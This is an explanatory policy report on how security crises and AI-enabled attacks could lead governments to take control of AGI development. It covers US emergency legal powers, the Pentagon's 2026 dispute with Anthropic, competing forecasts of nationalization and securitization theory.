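# Security crises and AI-enabled attacks as potential triggers for state AGI programs

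## What would it mean for a crisis to trigger a state AGI program?

A government has a state AGI program when it owns a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or directs the project's goals, resources and timing. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, although definitions vary. In 2026, private companies do most of the work toward AGI in both the United States and China. A security crisis could change that, because governments sometimes take steps in an emergency that they had refused before.

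The companies approach AGI by building frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of President Trump, puts the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. All of them depend on compute, meaning specialized chips and enough time on them to train the models.

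Governments see these models as a security matter because their general skills can be used as weapons. A model that repairs faulty software can also find the flaws an attacker needs, and one that explains laboratory methods to a student may also explain them to someone making a pathogen. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. By June, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, news outlets had reported that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. American officials thus wanted to use the same model whose dangers they had to contain. Some developers have encouraged the government to take part. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* cites the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in biological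 and nuclear defense, which no company can replicate.

### Four degrees of control

Nationalization is the most extreme of four degrees of government involvement in AI development. In order of increasing control, the state can be kept informed, set conditions on the release of AI systems, direct the work, or take ownership.

At the lowest degree of state control, the developer makes every decision but has to tell the government about some of them. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, required companies to notify the government of plans to train any model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and to share the results of their safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that companies never had to run any particular test.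 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A state that puts conditions on release lets a developer build what it likes, but officials decide whether, when or to whom the developer can supply the result. For example, an American company can spend years developing a new drug but cannot sell it until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

When the state directs work, it sets the goal and pays for the means, but the company doing it can stay private. Boeing built the B-29 bomber for the US Army on those terms during the Second World War, in a program that cost more than the atomic bomb.

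The fourth degree is government ownership. In 2009 the US Treasury took about 61 percent of General Motors during the carmaker's bankruptcy. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump raised a milder version for AI in June 2026, when he spoke to reporters about partial government ownership of AI companies.

A state AGI program is an effort to build AGI that the government directs or wholly owns. A passive minority stake in an AI company would not qualify, and neither would reporting requirements or release permits. Owning a company does not always give the government more control than buying from it. The Treasury left the daily running of General Motors to its executives, whereas the Army, as a customer, told Boeing what kind of aircraft it wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse examines the extreme form of a state program, a single project under the US government's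 direct control. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for something close to this, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

Chinese officials already require developers to register models, and they influence private firms through procurement, compute allocation and partnerships with state-owned enterprises. They can therefore direct much of what a lab does without taking it over, a pattern The Cairo Review calls "steering before seizure".

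### Control and pace

Pace is a separate scale that measures whether a government's response speeds up frontier development (acceleration) or slows it down (restriction). A state may take control of a technology to hold it back or to get it sooner, so the amount of control it takes does not determine the pace.

In the summer of 2026, US government control over AI increased while model releases slowed. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to Mythos and to Fable, Anthropic's public version of it, and the public lost access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress regards the result as effectively a licensing system. However,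 the delay to GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, and holding back a release need not slow training, which a company can continue in private. In a clearer case from biology, the US government withheld new funding from 2014 to 2017 for experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and the research itself slowed.

The American atomic bomb project is the standard example of state control and speed increasing together, but the government was involved for two years before it did much to speed up the work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts the project's beginnings in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In 1939, Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, and the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000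 of research money. Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The United States did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941, and it tested a bomb in July 1945.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Aschenbrenner told this history because he expected something similar to happen with AI. He predicted that fear would take hold in Washington "around 26/27", that officials would ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. Part of the pressure would come from frightening demonstrations, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. He also thought it fairly likely that the discovery of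 Chinese spies in American labs would be a major factor in finally triggering the project. He thought the government could run the project without seizing the companies, which might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner's reasons mostly concern what a company cannot do. He argues that a startup cannot protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what could become the world's most powerful weapon. Someone might also have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months for safety while intelligence reports showed China racing ahead. These are reasons to want a government project. To argue that officials would act on them, he cites the response to Covid-19. He says that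 in early 2020 the US government went from dismissing the virus to shutting down the country and spending trillions of dollars within a few weeks.

The main alternative appeared that August, when Cheng and Katzke (2024) argued in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would gain control in steps, adding measures as its security worries grew and turning to full ownership only as a last resort. Full ownership would be difficult because several of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion each and their AI labs were hard to separate from the rest of the business. Officials who wanted to stay ahead of China would also hesitate to end the competition that had produced the American lead. They could get most of what security required through reporting rules, security clearances, limits on customers or seats on company boards. Replying to a reader of *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and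 Katzke wrote that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. They also predicted that the United States would not choose to slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China.

This thesis is too broad, because if every new rule counts as a step toward soft nationalization, the forecast is almost impossible to get wrong. Another reader objected that governments monitor and contract with many industries that nobody would call even softly nationalized, and the authors agreed that the term fit such measures poorly.

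Both forecasts allow for private ownership, but they disagree about concentration and timing. Aschenbrenner expected one project, soon after the first real alarm. Cheng and Katzke expected many separate measures, with no single moment at which the state takes over. Events up to December 2026 look more like Cheng and Katzke's forecast, though Aschenbrenner's date for the project has not yet passed. He was right that alarm would reach Washington in 2026, but the companies still compete with one another, and officials have intervened in releases without taking over the direction of research. Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

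### Telling a trigger from a coincidence

Five kinds of crisis could plausibly push a government further:

- an AI-enabled cyberattack, in which models find or exploit the flaws that let attackers in
- an AI accident, in which a system does serious harm that nobody intended
- the use of AI to prepare a biological attack
- a rival's breakthrough, above all one with military uses
- a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it, which would threaten the supply of the most advanced chips.

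Pressure for state control can build without a crisis. The Cairo Review lists military dependence among the possible triggers in the United States, since armed forces that rely on frontier models will demand assured access to them. State control may therefore already be increasing when a crisis arrives, so the crisis may not be the reason a government acts afterward.

A trigger is an event after which a government takes a step that it had refused or not considered before. A recent record of officials rejecting the step is stronger evidence of a trigger than earlier silence about it. Documents from the time of the decision are better evidence than later speeches, because by then officials know which reason sounds best. The step should also address the danger that the event exposed. New rules on software flaws would make sense after a cyberattack, while a tax on data centers would need some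 other explanation. If a similar event elsewhere produced no response, or another government took the same step without such an event, other causes contributed. If officials had drafted the measure before the event, the event may explain little beyond the timing.

The US policy shift of 2026 passes most of this test. On his first day in office, Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described how, fifteen months later and after Mythos, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 cited "new national security considerations", as quoted in law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order still ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce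 Department imposed its export controls.

Officials may have wanted to punish Anthropic as well as contain its model, because the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February. Their request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that this fight was not the only cause, since they had no such dispute with OpenAI. The case also shows that a trigger may not require a major attack. Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do was enough to change policy before anyone had used the model in one.

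Greater alarm about AI safety does not always lead a government to take more control. In September 2026, after what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet", Trump had leading developers sign a one-page accord that left them to police themselves. Days later, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), he put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders warned companies in October against reporting incidents late, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An observer who stopped there would have seen a demand for information and no new power over releases,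 but responses can come later. By early December the task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

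## What powers could a government use in an emergency?

An American president who wanted more control over AI in a crisis could act without waiting for Congress. Existing laws let officials make a company fill military orders first, stop it from serving foreigners, exclude it from government contracts and keep certain inventions secret. Congress wrote most of these laws with physical goods in mind, so it is often unclear how far they apply to AI models. These laws matter more in the United States than their counterparts would in China, where companies can seldom challenge the state in court.

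### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act allows the most government intervention in a company's business. Congress passed it for the Korean War. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, Farber (2026) describes it as "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government".

The main tool of the US Defense Production Act is the priority order. An official marks a contract as "rated", and the supplier must accept it and fill it before any unrated order. An official acting for the president can do this without a declared emergency, as long as the official judges the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them routine. In March 2020, Trump used the power more publicly to press General Motors to build ventilators.

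Allocation goes further by letting the government decide how a company divides its materials, services or facilities among different uses. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply. Officials have rarely used allocation in recent decades, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to restrict exports of masks and gloves.

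The Act also lets the government fund production through purchases, loans or grants once the president has determined that a resource is essential to defense and that industry will not supply enough of it in time. In October 2026, Trump planned to spend up to $150 million this way on oil refineries (US Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Two weeks later, he officially determined that shortfalls in energy production put national defense at risk (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general economic tool by stretching the meaning of national defense. If refineries qualify for this funding, data centers and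 AI chips would easily qualify too.

Officials can also demand information from companies by survey or subpoena. Biden's 2023 reporting rule for large training runs relied on this part of the Act. If the president finds that national defense may face a direct threat, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and protect the participants from antitrust suits. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 2026 memorandum on munitions and supply chains in which Trump used the Act's wording for that finding. A similar finding for AI might let rival labs pool chips or security staff, which is the closest the Act comes to a merged national project.

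### Emergency economic powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents have used the law mainly for sanctions. In January 2021, Trump used it to order rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, because hackers had been renting computing power anonymously.

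The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is poorly suited to taking over an American lab. Foreign funds hold shares in several labs, which might give government lawyers grounds to invoke it, but the law is aimed at foreign dealings and exempts most exchanges of "informational materials". That exemption helped TikTok in 2020, when courts blocked Trump's attempt to ban the app. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the justices will not read its general wording as broadly as a president might like.

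The government can use export controls without an emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. It can also require one to share technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which could cut a lab's foreign researchers off from their work. Officials normally publish new controls as regulations, but they can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter saying that particular exports now need a license. The letter takes effect at once, and the government does not have to announce it. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 AI chips, and the public learned of it from the company's filing for investors.

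Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 law from most of the procedures and court review that apply to other agencies' decisions. A company under such an order, as Anthropic was in June 2026, therefore has few grounds to challenge it besides the Constitution. The government can use this power only to stop a company from supplying something, not to make a lab build a model or hand one over.

### Secrecy

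Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency judges that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. Thousands of orders are in force. In 1978 the office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device. The office withdrew the order within months after a public outcry. The law covers only inventions for which someone has sought a patent, so an AI lab can avoid it by keeping its training methods as trade secrets.

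Classification has a similar gap. Under a 2009 executive order from President Obama, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. They can't classify a lab's private research until the lab does the work for the government. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who discovers it. Congress would have to pass a comparable law to make private AI research secret from the start.

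### The government as customer and shareholder

Two laws let the government, as a customer, exclude technology suppliers that it considers a security risk. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010 because it feared that foreign adversaries would tamper with military computer systems. Before using it, the secretary of defense must consult procurement officials, state in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly. A company excluded under it has 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

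The government can also buy into a company. By November 2026 it held stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). It began in August 2025 by buying 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which made it the largest single shareholder. Much of that money came from grants that the government had already promised Intel but not yet paid. Buying a stake this way requires no emergency because the company agrees to it, although Intel could hardly ignore a government that still held its grant money.

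Klaassen calls these stakes "bids for control". The Intel stake brought little formal control, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The government gained more control over US Steel in June 2025 without buying an ordinary stake. As a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan, it received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain plant closures and a move of the headquarters. A golden share may suit AI companies better, because even a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $100 billion.

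### Steel mills and railroads

None of these powers gives a government a general right to seize a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would leave the army short of weapons, so he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

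Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that Truman's rested on neither. When Congress wrote its main law on strikes in 1947, it considered giving the government the power to seize property and decided against it. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to take some property, but Truman's lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953. Later courts have relied most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the president defies its will.

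President Wilson had lawfully taken over a larger industry for much longer. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, he put the railroads under federal operation when loaded freight cars were clogging the lines to the eastern ports. They stayed under federal operation until March 1920. An Army spending law of August 1916 let him take control of transport systems in time of war. In March 1918, Congress guaranteed the owners a yearly payment based on their average earnings over three earlier years and limited federal control to 21 months after the peace. The Supreme Court upheld the federal managers' freight rates after North Dakota challenged them.

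The outcomes differed because Wilson had permission from Congress and Truman did not. The seriousness of the emergency mattered much less, since both men acted in wartime and the Court did not deny that the country needed steel. A president who seized an AI lab today would be closer to Truman's position. The Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods, but it covers "articles or materials", and access to a model may be neither. *Youngstown* is therefore an obstacle in the first days of a crisis, but a frightened Congress could soon remove it by passing a new law.

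### Compensation and free speech

Even when a valid law authorizes a takeover, the government must pay for the private property it takes. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owner was due compensation for the lost customer routes as well as for the use of the plant. The Court has also treated trade secrets as property, which suggests that the government would have to pay for a model's parameters. Compensation for a leading lab could be enormous. However, the company would usually have to claim the money afterward, and the claim would not stop the takeover.

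The government can owe a business less for shutting it down than for taking it over. In 1942, federal officials closed most of the country's gold mines so that the miners and equipment could be used to mine more useful metals. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. By the same reasoning, a temporary ban on large training runs might require no compensation, while taking over the data centers used for them would.

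The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions. It may also limit government orders to change a model's outputs, but this is less certain. Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the disputes over encryption software in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's parameters or outputs count as speech. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon has now seriously tested the protection against punishment.

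### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address what AI had made possible in surveillance. Its contracts had always included both limits, but Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a use it disliked.

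On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

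The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers under both supply chain laws on March 3. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

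Anthropic sued twice because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that section 3252 concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that the government had no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government's lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its type. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Above all, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Michael had complained in his memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the measures came one day after Amodei's statement.

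Anthropic lost one argument in San Francisco. Relying on *Youngstown*, it had argued that Trump lacked the power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin held that it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A president has much stronger authority to decide what his own agencies buy than to seize a private steel mill, as in *Youngstown*.

The D.C. Circuit, which handled the case under the 2018 law, refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. As quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during an active conflict. On September 25 they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. In the opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case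 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior whenever it trained a new version, and the military would need new versions.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. The two courts really disagree about why the Pentagon acted; the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law. Lin has the better evidence of retaliation in the case of the ban on all business with military contractors, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The Washington court's explanation is more plausible for the narrower step of removing Claude from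 those systems.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law required some deception and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, officials can use the 2018 law to press AI companies on contract terms even if no attack or accident has occurred. Anthropic has told the courts that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

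As of late November 2026, each side had won one case. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban, the ban on business with contractors and the designation under the older law. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case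 Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018.

### An order for first call on a lab's compute

If the Pentagon wanted a lab to put military work ahead of everything else on its chips during a crisis, the Defense Production Act would be the natural law to use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is aimed at foreign dealings, export controls cannot compel anyone to provide a service, and blacklisting would push away the lab the military needed.

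Officials would probably begin by demanding information about how many chips the lab had and how it was using them. The Pentagon could then place a priority, or "rated", order for computing time. If the lab rented its chips, as many do, the order might have to go to the cloud company that owned them. The government could use allocation to reserve capacity before it knew exactly what it needed. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a "set-aside" requires a company to keep capacity free for rated orders it has not yet received. Officials would first have to show that ordinary priority orders would not be enough or would badly disrupt normal supply.

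*Youngstown* would not help the lab much, because Congress has authorized such orders. Its lawyers would do better to argue that this particular order exceeded the Act. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may refuse an order for something it does not sell, or something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders only up to the amount or share it sold. A lab that used half its chips for training and the rest to serve customers could argue that the military could claim only the second half. The rule on set-asides may not contain the same exception, which would give the government a reason to use a set-aside instead.

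A claim for compensation would also be weak as long as the Pentagon paid the normal price. Customers who lost their place in the queue would probably get nothing. The Act protects a company from lawsuits over contracts it breaks to comply with it, and in 1923 the Supreme Court denied compensation to a steel buyer after the government requisitioned the mill's whole output.

Free speech arguments would matter more if the order covered the model as well as the chips. The order Hegseth threatened in February would have covered the model, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude and the dispute was over the conditions. A supplier may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery. No court has settled the question,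 since Hegseth chose the designation instead.

The lab would probably comply with the order and challenge it in court afterward. Willfully refusing a rated order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and the D.C. Circuit's decision in April suggests that judges would hesitate to suspend a military order during a conflict. By the time a court ruled, the military could have had the chips for months. The lab's next training run would be delayed if the military used the chips to run existing models. If the military trained its own model on them, the order would have given the government the beginnings of a state AGI program.

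## How does a danger come to justify emergency measures?

Most of the laws an American president could use on an AI company let officials decide when a danger is serious enough to justify action. But they often still have to persuade others, such as members of Congress, judges or the public. Political scientists call this securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts emergency measures.

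Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed securitization theory in the 1990s to explain why governments treat some dangers as security matters and leave others to ordinary politics. The number of deaths does not explain the difference. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism does. Yet governments have suspended civil rights and gone to war over terrorism.

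### The parts of a security claim

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde write that the process begins when a securitizing actor, usually a political or military leader, declares that something will not survive unless people act at once. The thing in danger is called the referent object. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religion or a species, as long as people think it has "a legitimate claim to survival". If an audience accepts the claim, it tolerates an extraordinary measure, one that the normal rules would not allow, such as secrecy, special powers or the use of force.

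President Truman made such a claim successfully in March 1947, when he asked Congress for $400 million to help Greece and Turkey resist communism. Congress agreed, and a year later it funded the much larger Marshall Plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, places Truman in a long bipartisan tradition of using fear, and sometimes exaggerating threats, to win support. But the focus on a global communist threat also helped Senator Joseph McCarthy rise to power, and political opponents then targeted members of Truman's administration.

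Buzan and his colleagues call an attempt to win over an audience a "securitizing move" and call it securitization only if the audience accepts it. An audience can believe in the threat and still reject the measure, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 after Truman seized the steel mills.

The 1998 book lists three facilitating conditions that make success more likely:

- The speaker describes a threat to survival, a point after which it will be too late, and a way out.
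- The speaker has authority with the audience.
- The threat resembles something that people already fear, such as tanks on a border.

A crisis helps justify emergency measures mainly by making the danger easier to believe. A warning that AI could shut down a power grid is more credible after a cyberattack has shut one down. However, *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that security claims about AGI will become more persuasive even without direct experience of harm, as AI systems come closer to offering a decisive military advantage. Security agencies also have an advantage over others in this debate because they can classify the evidence and limit who takes part.

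An audience's acceptance of a claim doesn't prove that the danger is real. The Copenhagen School generally preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics, where opponents can question the evidence and weigh the drawbacks of proposed measures. Some critics reply that a danger such as climate change is serious enough to need emergency measures.

### Who has to be convinced?

Stritzel (2007) wrote that the Copenhagen School had only begun to turn its idea into a comprehensive theory. Thierry Balzacq had argued in 2005 that the school gave too much weight to words. In his view, speakers choose arguments to suit the audience and the moment, so a speech that fails one year may succeed the next, after an attack. He also distinguished moral support, such as public approval, from the formal support of a body that can authorize the measure. The school's facilitating conditions leave some room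 for context, but the 1998 book has little on how a speaker wins over one audience and not another.

The school also used two different ideas of what a security claim does. It took one from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that saying "I do" at a wedding changes the world as well as describing it. The marriage is valid whether or not the guests approve, but the 1998 book also requires a security claim to convince an audience. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article about the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", points out that performing an act in saying something is different from persuading someone by saying it.

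In the United States, a president who declares a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act gains new powers at once, even if few people believe there is an emergency. But a president who wanted $100 billion for a state AGI program would have to persuade Congress.

Didier Bigo, a leading member of the Paris School, objects that scholars who look for dramatic speeches miss most of what security agencies do. Police forces, border officials and intelligence services extend their reach through databases, watch lists and risk scores, usually without announcing an emergency. Some of the US government's influence over AI has grown this way. The Commerce Department can restrict a company's exports with a private letter. According to The Cairo Review, multiple AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to advanced models, whether or not any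 rule requires it.

The 1998 book partly answers this objection. Where a threat persists, people build institutions around it and no longer need to argue that it is urgent. In the Netherlands, for example, mentioning the dikes is enough. But somebody first had to establish that priority, and routine alone does not easily explain a sudden step such as the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. Bigo's account fits the gradual growth of control that Cheng and Katzke forecast, while the Copenhagen account is closer to the single alarm that Aschenbrenner expected.

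It is also hard to tell when an audience has accepted a claim. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* argues that researchers need a better way to identify which audiences a speaker must persuade. Without one, they can easily argue in a circle, treating the emergency measure as proof that the audience agreed and then using that agreement to explain the measure.

For AI in the United States, the law partly solves this problem by specifying whose consent each step requires. The executive branch can impose export controls with almost no outside consent, but seizing a lab would probably require an act of Congress. A level of alarm that is enough to restrict a model could therefore be far too low for the government to take over the company that made it.

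### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

In *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) use the term macrosecuritization for a security claim that presents a danger on a larger scale than the state. Many smaller security disputes can become part of such a claim, as they did during the Cold War. Claims about a danger to the whole world succeed less easily than claims about a danger to a nation, because states and other political groups readily come to see one another as threats, while a speaker who warns of a danger to everyone struggles to find an audience that can act on it.

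Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why governments so often fail to act on threats to humanity. His dissertation examined the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014, according to the abstract on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears found that success depends mainly on whether the great powers agree. If their leaders fear one another more than the danger they share, they put national power first. That is more likely when the balance of power is unstable, when groups that stress national security have more influence at home, and when leaders themselves see a rival as the greater threat.

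The negotiations over atomic energy fit this explanation well. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, while the Americans wanted working controls before giving up anything. Both governments said they wanted to protect the world, but neither would risk being the weaker power while waiting for an agreement.

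Biological weapons are harder for Sears's argument to explain. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that states first dismantled their programs for national security reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its own program partly to reduce the risk that adversaries would acquire such weapons. A measure taken to protect the nation therefore also protected humanity, though incompletely, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept a large weapons program.

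*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) offers a different explanation for the failures, based on how people think about time, because calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's time could run out. It also criticizes researchers for neglecting unsuccessful claims. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) questions whether Sears's proposed remedy, a security policy centered on human survival, would protect humanity or extend power across the globe. This question matters for AI because an agency strong enough to stop every dangerous training run would need extensive surveillance powers.

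*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, uses the atomic bomb to explain why an early failure is hard to undo. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures and says Stalin seems never to have considered them. By the time people widely recognized the threat, eliminating the weapons had become costly and difficult. The author thinks AI could follow the same course because the risk in any one period may look small next to the profit from building a slightly better model. This comparison is less certain than the history because nuclear deterrence has to work indefinitely, while many researchers hope to solve AI's main safety problems once and for all.

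### Two ways to frame AI

For frontier AI, the theory predicts that speakers who say a rival threatens the nation will usually want to build AI faster than the rival does, while those who say the technology threatens humanity will usually want to slow it down, preferably together with other countries.

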